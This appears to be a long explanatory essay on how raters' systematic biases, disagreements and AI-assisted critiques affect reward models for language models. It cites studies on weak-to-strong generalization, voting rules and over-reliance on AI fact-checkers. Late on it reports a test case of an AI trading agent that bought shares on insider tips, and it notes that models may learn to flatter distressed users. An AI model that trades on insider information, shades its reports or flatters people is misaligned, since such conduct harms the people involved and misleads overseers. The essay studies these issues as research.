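The effect of wrong labels depends a great deal on whether the errors follow a pattern. In a simplified experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues gave a strong model two sets of labels with the same accuracy. When the mistakes were random, the strong model averaged them out and became much more accurate than its labels. But when the mistakes came from a supervisor that the strong model could imitate perfectly, the strong model ended up hardly better than the supervisor.

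Other experiments varied the pattern of errors but not their number. When the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, for example, models learned the errors quickly. In the most extreme test, the researchers added the weak model's answer to every question, so that the strong model could easily copy it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to 5% even with the added confidence term.

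In the main experiments, larger models copied fewer of the small model's mistakes than medium-sized ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this encouraging result may not hold for human raters. A language model has no particular reason to have learned how a smaller model makes mistakes, but its training text is full of information about how people make them, so human errors may be among the easiest for it to imitate.

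Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn this idea into an equation. In their simplest case, a model trained on a supervisor's labels has an average squared error of:

**the part of the truth the model cannot represent + the part of the supervisor's error it can**

In one of their examples, supervisors have an average squared error of 5, and the model trained on their labels ends up with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on whether it can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error. This could happen if, for instance, the model would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels, and the supervisors' error divides into parts of 4 and 1. The model's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it learns only the small part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it learns only the large part.

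The result applies to simple linear models, or to a simple layer trained on top of a fixed network, so it is only a guide to full language model training. But it suggests that capable models would filter out little of the raters' bias, because they can easily represent confidence, flattery and polish.

Li and Cai also prove that disagreements among supervisors cannot reveal an error they all share, just as ratings alone cannot separate considered values from shared bias. Even unlimited extra examples do not help if they lack correct labels. A modest number of correct labels can help, at least in deciding how much to trust each supervisor, because they only have to settle the differences that the other data leave open. For human feedback, those correct labels would be the verdicts people reach on reflection.

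Systematic errors can do more damage when the mix of cases changes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak model may rely partly on the background. In theory, a strong model with enough labels always improves on the weak one if unusual photographs, such as a cow in a desert, are equally common in both models' training data. If they are not, the improvement shrinks with the square of the difference and can disappear even with unlimited labels.

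Something similar could happen with raters. A rater who trusts a confident tone may judge well on everyday questions, where confident answers are usually right, but badly on prompts chosen to be difficult. Liu and colleagues found that retraining the strong model on the examples it was most confident about improved results on several sets of images. Such retraining would help less with human bias if the model had also become confident in the raters' mistakes.

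Other attempts to clean up the labels have the same limit. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning which of the weak model's labels to trust, because a strong model inherits the weak model's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets it correct them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) studies methods in which the strong model rewrites the weak labels before training on them, much as Ye and colleagues did with their workers' examples. The rewritten labels were better than the originals, but they kept some bias from wrong concepts and were not as good as correct labels.

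### Why mathematics may be a poor guide to values

In mathematics, the same standard of correctness applies at every level. Dividing by zero is a mistake in a school exercise and in a research paper, so a reward model that learns to spot it in one may spot it in the other. Questions of value are often hard because the things a person cares about conflict, as when honesty would hurt a grieving friend. Easy cases lack this conflict. A seller shouldn't hide a car's faulty brakes, because that would be dishonest, unkind, dangerous and likely to end in court. Since these considerations all favor the same answer, a model would not learn from a thousand such cases how much weight to give each consideration when they conflict.

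The same problem arises for the snap and reflective targets. Training only on cases where quick judgments are right would remove the evidence for the snap target but add none for the reflective one. When the two targets conflict, the model's behavior would depend on what it kept from pretraining, and Christian and colleagues' results suggest that what is kept can differ between Llama and Gemma.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that use easy labels, or none, to draw out a language model's knowledge of what is true. In one test, each PolitiFact statement had a label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Most methods picked up political leaning even when the researchers prompted the model about accuracy, because leaning was the more prominent feature to the model.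 Performance also fell on mathematics problems when the researchers added a character who agreed with one of the solutions, right or wrong. So even in mathematics, transfer can fail when something else in the text stands out more than correctness.

The researchers also mixed mathematics solutions with typical liberal or conservative opinions. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, which have no agreed answer. None of the methods they tried did this reliably. A model that treats a contested opinion as simply true or false could confidently present one group's quick reaction, or its own leaning from pretraining, as the right answer for everyone.

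Some values may not be prominent in pretraining. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a hypothetical person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. A method that relied only on the model's own sense of a good poem predicted this person's choices no better than chance. The example is odd, but people's considered views also depend on their own commitments and circumstances, and a model can't infer these without input from them.

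Choosing the easy cases is also harder for advice than for competition problems, which come with official difficulty levels and known answers. A rater judging advice can only go by how easy the judgment felt, and confident mistakes feel easy too. Someone who has never heard of botulism might find the garlic oil question very easy. Developers could ask raters to research a sample of their judgments and keep the kinds of case where the answer rarely changes, but they would then be collecting reflective verdicts after all.

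Failure would also be harder to notice. Every experiment described here could measure transfer because it had correct answers to the hard questions, or a stand-in for them. Hase and colleagues name this as a limit of their study, and Kordi and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to areas where reliable answers are hard to get. To test transfer for values, researchers would have to train reward models from several base models on cases where people's quick and considered judgments agree, then test them on cases where the two conflict, using considered judgments collected separately. If the models gave different answers on those cases, the answers to questions the ratings had left open would depend on which pretrained model a developer started from.

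## Averaging raters who disagree

In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a competition in England to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Many guesses were far off, but people overestimated about as much as they underestimated, so their errors cancelled out.

Averaging ratings of AI answers could cancel raters' independent noise in the same way. But the ox is a favourable case, because it had a weight nobody disputed and the crowd as a whole didn't lean towards guessing too high or too low.

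### When a majority beats its members

Suppose five people independently choose between two answers, and each has a 70% chance of choosing the one they would endorse on reflection. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

**10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84**

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of picking three or four people out of five. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time, better than any of its members. (Majority voting also helped raters in a Google DeepMind fact-checking study, described in the next section.)

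Now suppose that all five are drawn to confident answers, and that in cases where the confident answer is wrong, each is right only 40% of the time. The same formula shows that the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Adding more raters widens the gap:

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
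|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99% | 2% |

A real dataset contains both kinds of case, so a gain in overall accuracy can hide a loss in the conflict cases. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of comparisons and 20% of the time on the rest, the conflict cases. One rater is right 74% of the time overall, and a majority of five is right 85% of the time. But in the conflict cases, voting lowers accuracy from 20% to 6%. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would conclude that voting had improved the labels, although it had made them a worse guide to the cases where the snap and reflective targets differ.

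### Averaging with one rating per item

A reward model averages over raters even if no two people rate the same pair of answers. Imagine 1,000 comparisons between a confident answer and a cautious one, each rated by a different person, in which 600 people choose the confident answer. If the model finds no other feature that explains their choices, its best prediction is a 60% chance for the confident answer every time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gives confidence a lead of 0.41 points. The model has in effect held a vote among 1,000 people on whether confidence is good. (A model that trained on the same data many times might memorise individual choices instead.)

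*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) states the assumption behind this, which is that each rater is a random draw from the population and each label is an unbiased sign of what the population prefers. The paper calls this assumption "wisdom of the crowd" and illustrates it with Galton's ox. But Galton's crowd was estimating the ox's weight, which didn't depend on what the crowd thought, while the raters' labels are used to estimate the crowd's own opinion. If 73% of people would pick the dangerous garlic oil answer, a sample of raters in which 73% picked it would satisfy the assumption.

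### Random mistakes and shared ones

Reward models can perform well even when many of their training labels are randomly wrong. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, took four public preference datasets and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the comparisons. They trained reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters on the altered data. Performance held up until they had swapped 30–40% of the labels. At 30%, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best accuracy on new comparisons.

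The worst combination kept 79% of the model's best accuracy, which is a bigger loss than it sounds because guessing gets half of the comparisons right. If the model's best had been 70%, for example, accuracy would have fallen to about 55%.

Randomly swapping labels does little harm because it weakens a preference without reversing it. If 90% of raters prefer an answer, swapping 30% of the labels leaves 66% in its favour (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). It remains the favourite until half of the labels are swapped. Shen and colleagues found that the reward models' predictions moved towards 50% as the share of swapped labels grew.

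Burns and colleagues found that models quickly learn errors that follow a pattern, so a bias that raters share can reverse the preference. The swapping experiment could not have detected this problem because it measured accuracy against the original raters' choices, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as a correct answer.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated both kinds of error in the ratings used to train a system to combine scores from several judges. The system still performed reasonably well when 30% of the ratings had random errors. Its performance fell more when raters consistently scored too high or too low, and most when they used only part of the scale.

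Shared bias could also come from raters' working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences would shift in the same direction. In one of the paper's illustrations, stress affects 20% of ratings and raises their chance of favouring the validating answer by 15 percentage points. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, and collecting more ratings would not correct it.

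That small lead, 0.12 points in the Bradley–Terry formula, can grow in the next stage of training. For an ideally trained policy, the paper shows that the lead multiplies the odds of the validating answer by e^(lead/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a β of 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their ratings are about as informative as those of 48 independent people.

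These figures are all hypothetical. The paper offers an argument and a design for an audit, but no direct evidence that stress has changed preference ratings. Its evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators and safety labellers, who see a lot of disturbing material. The audit would check whether models offer extra validation mainly when prompts are about distress or loneliness, as the hypothesis predicts, or are equally warm about everything. The most direct test is whether raters come to favour validation as they see more distressing material, but only AI companies and their contractors have the data for it.

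### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

Averaging also assumes that each rater has a preference to contribute. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) checked this in two datasets. In one of them, PRISM (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), 1,500 people from many countries rated chatbot answers, often on contested topics, without guidelines on what made an answer good.

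In the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI system to give a helpful answer to each of 150 requests. The median participant took 65 minutes, including a questionnaire and a break, so these were snap judgments, typically made in less than 26 seconds each.

Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that someone with a real preference should give similar ratings to the same item on different occasions, and to the same request in different words. They counted a rater as inconsistent on a pair of very similar items if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The overall rate for PRISM is less certain, because it is 20% in the paper's main results and 55% in an appendix that counts far more pairs.

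The researchers then looked closely at 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given clearly different scores to the same answer to the same prompt. They sorted these into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What it reflects | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | A standard reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
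| Measurement artefact | Misreading or confusion about the task | An answer that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view that may not have settled yet | An answer agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the counts do not show how common each kind is among ratings in general. Sorting them also required guessing what people could plausibly have preferences about. Even a greeting, for example, might deserve different scores at different points in a conversation.

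Erratic individual raters distort an average less than raters who err in the same direction. PluriHarms contains an example of each. In one pair of requests, someone with a professional interest in security asks how to take an app apart to find its weaknesses. The two versions differ only in wording, but 22% of raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart. The average scores were still close, at 48.2 and 49.3, because some raters found one version more harmful and some the other, so the differences cancelled out.

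Both requests in the other pair were for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A similar share of raters, 24%, gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, and one person scored them 100 and 0. But this time the averages also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7, because raters as a group found one wording more alarming. More raters would only have measured this gap more precisely. The researchers themselves judged the two requests equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference. But if the requests were equivalent, at least one of the averages was wrong by seven points or more.

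### Whether consistent raters are more reflective

If inconsistent ratings reflect less of a real preference, a developer could try leaving them out. According to the abstract of the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, removing the least consistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. The effects in the study's detailed results are smaller.

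The researchers split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated harm 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

To study majority verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two. The 11% change from removing the less consistent raters is still enough to show that the choice of raters matters.

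It is much less clear that the new verdicts are closer to what people would endorse on reflection, partly because of how the study measured consistency for this result. PluriHarms raters never saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They compared this with how much the same person's ratings varied across randomly chosen prompts.

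Careful raters might do badly on this measure. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts that range from harmless to extremely dangerous. Someone who scores five requests about self-harm at 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90, because some are about warning signs and others are for methods, could count as less consistent than someone who scores them all at 90. This might explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, since a person who rates everything in a worrying theme as very harmful will be both strict and consistent.

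Repeating the same question would avoid that problem, but it would detect only the part of a person's error that changes from one occasion to the next. It would not reveal, for example, that a rater always prefers confident answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary for a valid rating but does not guarantee one, since a person can misunderstand "helpful" in the same way every time.

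Consistency is a poor fit for reflection, even as a necessary condition, because people who reflect sometimes change their minds. Someone who scores an answer at 63 one day and 85 the next may still be working out what they think, and the study suggests that such views may settle with deliberation. Removing these people's ratings would discard some of the cases where reflection would help most.

Consistency checks are still useful for finding raters who aren't reading or who have no opinion. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add only about 5% to the cost of a dataset. But they collected no reflective verdicts to compare with the ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model. A study could address both gaps by giving a sample of consistent and inconsistent raters time, facts and objections, then checking which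 group's first ratings were closer to its final ones.

### How training combines conflicting rankings

Even if every rater were perfectly reflective, training would still have to combine their different rankings into one score for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward modelling on a mixed group of raters amounts to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks options by their average position in voters' rankings. An answer's Borda score is equivalent to the average share of raters who prefer it to each other answer.

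Suppose someone who dislikes a friend's fiancé asks a chatbot whether to tell her. Answer A recommends telling her plainly, answer B recommends raising it gently, and answer C recommends saying nothing. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
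| A: tell her plainly | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B: raise it gently | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| C: say nothing | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

A majority prefers A to either alternative, but B has the highest Borda score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these percentages puts B's score about 0.31 above A's. The reward model would then predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A.

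*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the scores that best fit the ratings put answers in the same order as their Borda scores, which are their actual shares of wins. With the best fit, each answer's average predicted share of wins must equal its actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so ordering the answers by score must give the same result as ordering them by actual share.

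The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. That seems reasonable in this example, where nobody ranks the gentle approach last. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that the method can also favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

The order of A and B also depends on C. If the model had never written an answer that recommended saying nothing, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. Language models tend to write many versions of the same answer, and a second version of C would increase B's lead. How the reward model ranks two answers can therefore depend on what else the language model wrote. Better raters would not solve this, because it would be true even if all 100 rankings were reflective verdicts.

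The theorem assumes unlimited ratings, evenly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Other ways of preparing the ratings lead to other voting rules. Developers often reduce several people's ratings of a pair to the majority's choice before training. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which would put A first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a result that training follows pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison. Developers may therefore choose a voting rule without realising it when they decide how to collect and merge labels.

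Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that averaging works well if raters' errors are independent and about equally large for every answer. The reward model then ranks answers by their average value to raters. It can fail to do this when raters want different things.

Their example is a chatbot that advises school students about college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. For the rest, this information could decide whether they can afford to go. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and reading about the grants makes each of them worse off by 1 point and each low-income user better off by 20 points. The average benefit is 3.2 points per user, but 80% of raters prefer the answer without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

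Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, which leave out how strongly people feel. But they also warn that a system that gave full weight to the strongest preferences might serve a small group of extremists.

Reflection could help here if it led raters to consider what the chatbot should say to everyone, not just to them. A high-income student who learned that poorer students use the same chatbot might well want it to mention the grants. But raters who are asked "which answer do you prefer?" aren't being asked to consider other users.

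### Disagreements that reflection may not settle

Raters may disagree because some made a mistake, or because they want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people compared the same answers. They set aside trivial disagreements, such as those in which everyone had at most a slight preference. People still disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of comparisons in one dataset and 24% in the other.

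The researchers read samples of these disagreements and identified ten causes, several of which could apply to the same case. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. For example, raters disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer was better for a question about giving a gold or silver necklace. Some prompts were ambiguous, and the answers reflected different interpretations. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24% of disagreements. Overall, more than 75% involved causes such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt.

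In many of these cases, raters would probably still disagree after reflection, so there is no shared verdict for averaging to find. A person who wants a quick recommendation and a person who wants to understand the options could think for a day and still disagree about which answer is better. Some moral questions are similar. When a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer rejected the idea and the other listed some methods. Learning more about animals might change some people's minds, but others could know all the facts and still disagree about what people may do to a pet.

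The study doesn't show how many of these disagreements would remain after reflection, because nobody asked the raters to reconsider. Some people may prefer a long answer because it looks thorough, then change their minds after finding nothing useful in the extra 300 words. When people disagree because they know different things, as experts and crowd workers often do, more information might lead them to agree. If a prompt is ambiguous, the chatbot could ask what the user meant.

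Some of the disagreement in PluriHarms depends on who the raters are. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while men and people with more education or more liberal views gave lower ones. Raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. Most of the variation came from differences between the requests. But the patterns among raters are systematic, so adding more raters from the same population would not remove them. A company that hired a different mix of people would get somewhat different majority verdicts.

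Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one answer above the other by about as much when raters were divided as when they agreed, even if the training data included every rater's choice and not just the majority's. A policy trained with such a model receives nearly the same reward for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everybody likes.

One alternative is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that scored each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time, and was almost as accurate on helpfulness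 for ordinary prompts (66%, compared with 68%).

Developers can use such a model to find disputed cases and send them to better-informed raters. But a wide range does not show whether the raters disagree about facts or about values, or which of them would change their minds. The model also cannot reveal a bias that raters share, because the range is narrow whenever they agree.

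## Raters helped by AI critiques and evidence

Averaging ratings does not remove a bias that most raters share. Removing it requires changing what each rater knows, which assisted rating tries to do by showing raters AI-written critiques, evidence or suggested answers.

Suppose the rater in the garlic oil example also reads in a critique that the confident answer's storage advice could cause botulism. The rater had no time to find this objection but can check it in a minute or two, and their choice will then be much closer to the one they would make on reflection. In Corral and Rutchick's trolley experiments, reading opposing arguments changed people's ratings, while a two-minute wait alone made no detectable difference.

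AI critiques help raters only if a critique is easier to check than to write. Once someone points to the faulty line in a program, a programmer can often confirm the bug quickly, even if finding it would have taken hours. But a rater who can't check a critique has to either ignore it or trust it, and if they trust it, their rating reflects the AI's judgment.

### OpenAI's critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) trained language models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. One summary, for example, said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. People looking for flaws found about 50% more of them when they could see the model's critiques. They also found the planted flaws in deliberately misleading summaries 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques,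 but even these seemed to detect some flaws that they left out of their critiques.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise computer code. To create test cases, OpenAI paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, so haste doesn't explain the difference. They sometimes lacked knowledge that the task required, such as familiarity with a particular code library, and more time with the same program would not have supplied it.

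The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases the critique substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters scored "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may arise because people reviewed only the answers CriticGPT had flagged. Still, reviewers who saw an objection evidently disagreed with many of the first raters' approving ratings.

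CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so they were catching some of its mistakes. Later studies examined how reliably people catch such mistakes.

### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people to rate the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged each sentence, and the study treated their majority verdict as correct. The study's raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and had no special skill at fact-checking. In the first round, 475 of them worked without AI help but could search the web, and they took a little over two minutes per sentence.

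The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker, which worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select word-for-word quotations from the results.
4. Explain what the evidence implies about each claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict, so when the runs split almost evenly, confidence was close to 50%.

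| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

(An appendix gives the majority vote as 84.7%, which is still below the AI.)

The AI was better than people overall, but not when it was unsure. Its confidence was 62% or less on 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On these it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences therefore raised overall accuracy by

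**(71.3 − 60.5) × 280 / 1,918 ≈ 1.6 points**

When people could see the AI's evidence, their majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, and the same calculation gives a gain of about 3.5 points. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so both combined figures are probably slightly too high.

### Why showing the verdict misled people

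To find the best kind of help, Jain and colleagues split raters into ten groups. One group had no help, and the rest saw different parts of the AI's report. Some saw only search results, and others also saw the quotations the AI had selected, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. One group saw a "debate", in which one report argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

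Search results with selected quotations were the only kind of help that produced a statistically significant improvement on the 280 difficult sentences. The table compares them with no help and with a fuller report that included the AI's reasoning and verdict.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
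| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row. The fuller report helped more than quotations alone when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, raters did much worse than they would have unaided, which researchers call *over-reliance*. The gains and losses almost cancelled out, so the overall accuracy of 69.8% does not reflect the large change in which sentences people got wrong.

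Raters can easily stop thinking once they see a verdict. Someone who sees "Accurate" and a paragraph of reasons can agree without opening any of the sources, whereas someone who sees only quotations still has to decide what they show, and may notice that none of them supports the claim. The quotations could also be useful when the AI's conclusion was wrong, since the AI may have found the right page and misread it. A quotation from a food safety agency would give the garlic rater a fact to reason from, rather than an opinion to accept or reject, such as "Answer A is accurate".

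Raters over-relied on the AI even though they had been warned that it could be wrong and the screen repeated the warning. In a separate experiment, offering raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance either. Showing the verdict without reasons or a confidence score did less harm, and the harm was too small to distinguish from chance. The debate also avoided over-reliance, but it didn't improve accuracy. It contained twice as much text as any other kind of help, so people may have ignored it.

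The advantage of quotations is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and with that many comparisons, a result like the one for quotations (p = 0.023) could appear by chance. Raters who see only quotations also depend on the AI to choose them, and a one-sided selection could mislead raters even if it contained no false statements.

### Why the benefit faded

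Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with people from the same pool, many of whom now had practice. Without help, individual accuracy on all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. Unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences was 74.1%, higher than the earlier group's accuracy with the AI's quotations.

Quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full report, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters could probably find and judge evidence well enough themselves, so the AI helped them less when it was right but could still mislead them when it was wrong. Better raters may also have been more likely to return, which would explain some of the improvement.

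This also casts doubt on the 91.3% result. Its evidence-assisted ratings came from a round open to everyone who had taken part before, while the ratings behind the 89.3% result came from people new to the task. When the researchers later ran the two methods at the same time, combining the AI with unaided people gave 90.3% and combining it with people who saw quotations gave 90.5%. Sending the AI's uncertain cases to people helped in both comparisons, but the extra gain attributed to evidence may have come mostly from practice.

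### Help that copies the AI's mistakes

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used 1,886 questions covering fact-checking, expert knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. On questions where the AI was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with brief explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the AI's own 37.7%. The improvement came mainly from adopting the AI's correct suggestions: accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on the rest.

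Several of the same researchers then ran a larger study of tasks related to AI safety. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions in eight datasets. Raters had to decide, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether an AI's message was deceptive. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer.

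The researchers tested two kinds of help. In the first, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason, without indicating which it preferred. In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest for the rater.

| Questions | No help | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
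|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people with help corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time and wrong on roughly 1,370 questions. Unaided groups answered about 500 of these correctly, while groups who saw Sonnet's suggestions answered about 280 correctly. On questions Sonnet got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with suggested answers and 11.5 points with smaller questions.

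In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after several insider tips. Its report to its manager listed the tips among its information, so the dataset's label for the report is "not deceptive". All three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet suggested answers that included a "yes" (deceptive), where it claimed that the agent had tried to hide the real reason for the trade, and a "no", where it noted the partial disclosure. All three raters who saw these suggestions chose "yes", although they were less confident than the unaided raters.

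When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters usually missed the right answer. In the deception dataset, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer chose the right one. They had not been told which answer was Sonnet's top one, so its reasons for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive. Raters often had little to do on the smaller questions. In a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of them, and in most sessions it left none blank.

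The effects varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when law or medicine treats groups of people differently. Suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that called for a web search, because the assistant could not search. On detailed unsafe plans for the household robot, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with smaller questions.

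### The results on values

One of the eight datasets, Attune, concerns what people want from a conversation. It comes from *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), in which 11 people held 200 conversations with chatbots on subjects such as money, friends and politics. At each turn, the participants compared different replies and said which they preferred. Shi and colleagues turned these comparisons into 800 questions, in which a rater has to choose which of two replies the participant preferred.

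On the 412 test questions, unaided raters chose correctly 46.1% of the time. Raters given suggested answers scored 50.2%, and those given smaller questions scored 44.7%. Guessing would give about 50%, so none of the groups showed any real ability to predict the participants' preferences. Sonnet did little better on its own, at 53.4%.

These results are weak evidence about whether help brings ratings closer to reflective verdicts, because raters did not see the earlier conversation, which may have explained the participant's choice. In one example, a reply about music and hormones ended by asking about a film the user had watched. Both assistants treated this as a flaw because the visible text had not mentioned the film, and all six assisted raters rejected the reply. The participant and all three unaided raters had preferred it. The question about the film might have made sense to someone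 who had seen the earlier conversation.

The participants also gave their preferences in the same session as the conversation, because Lubrano and colleagues wanted to preserve live emotional reactions. They examined each turn in detail and drafted their own reply before comparing the options, so their choices were more careful than a thumbs-up. But nobody asked them a week later whether they still agreed with their choices.

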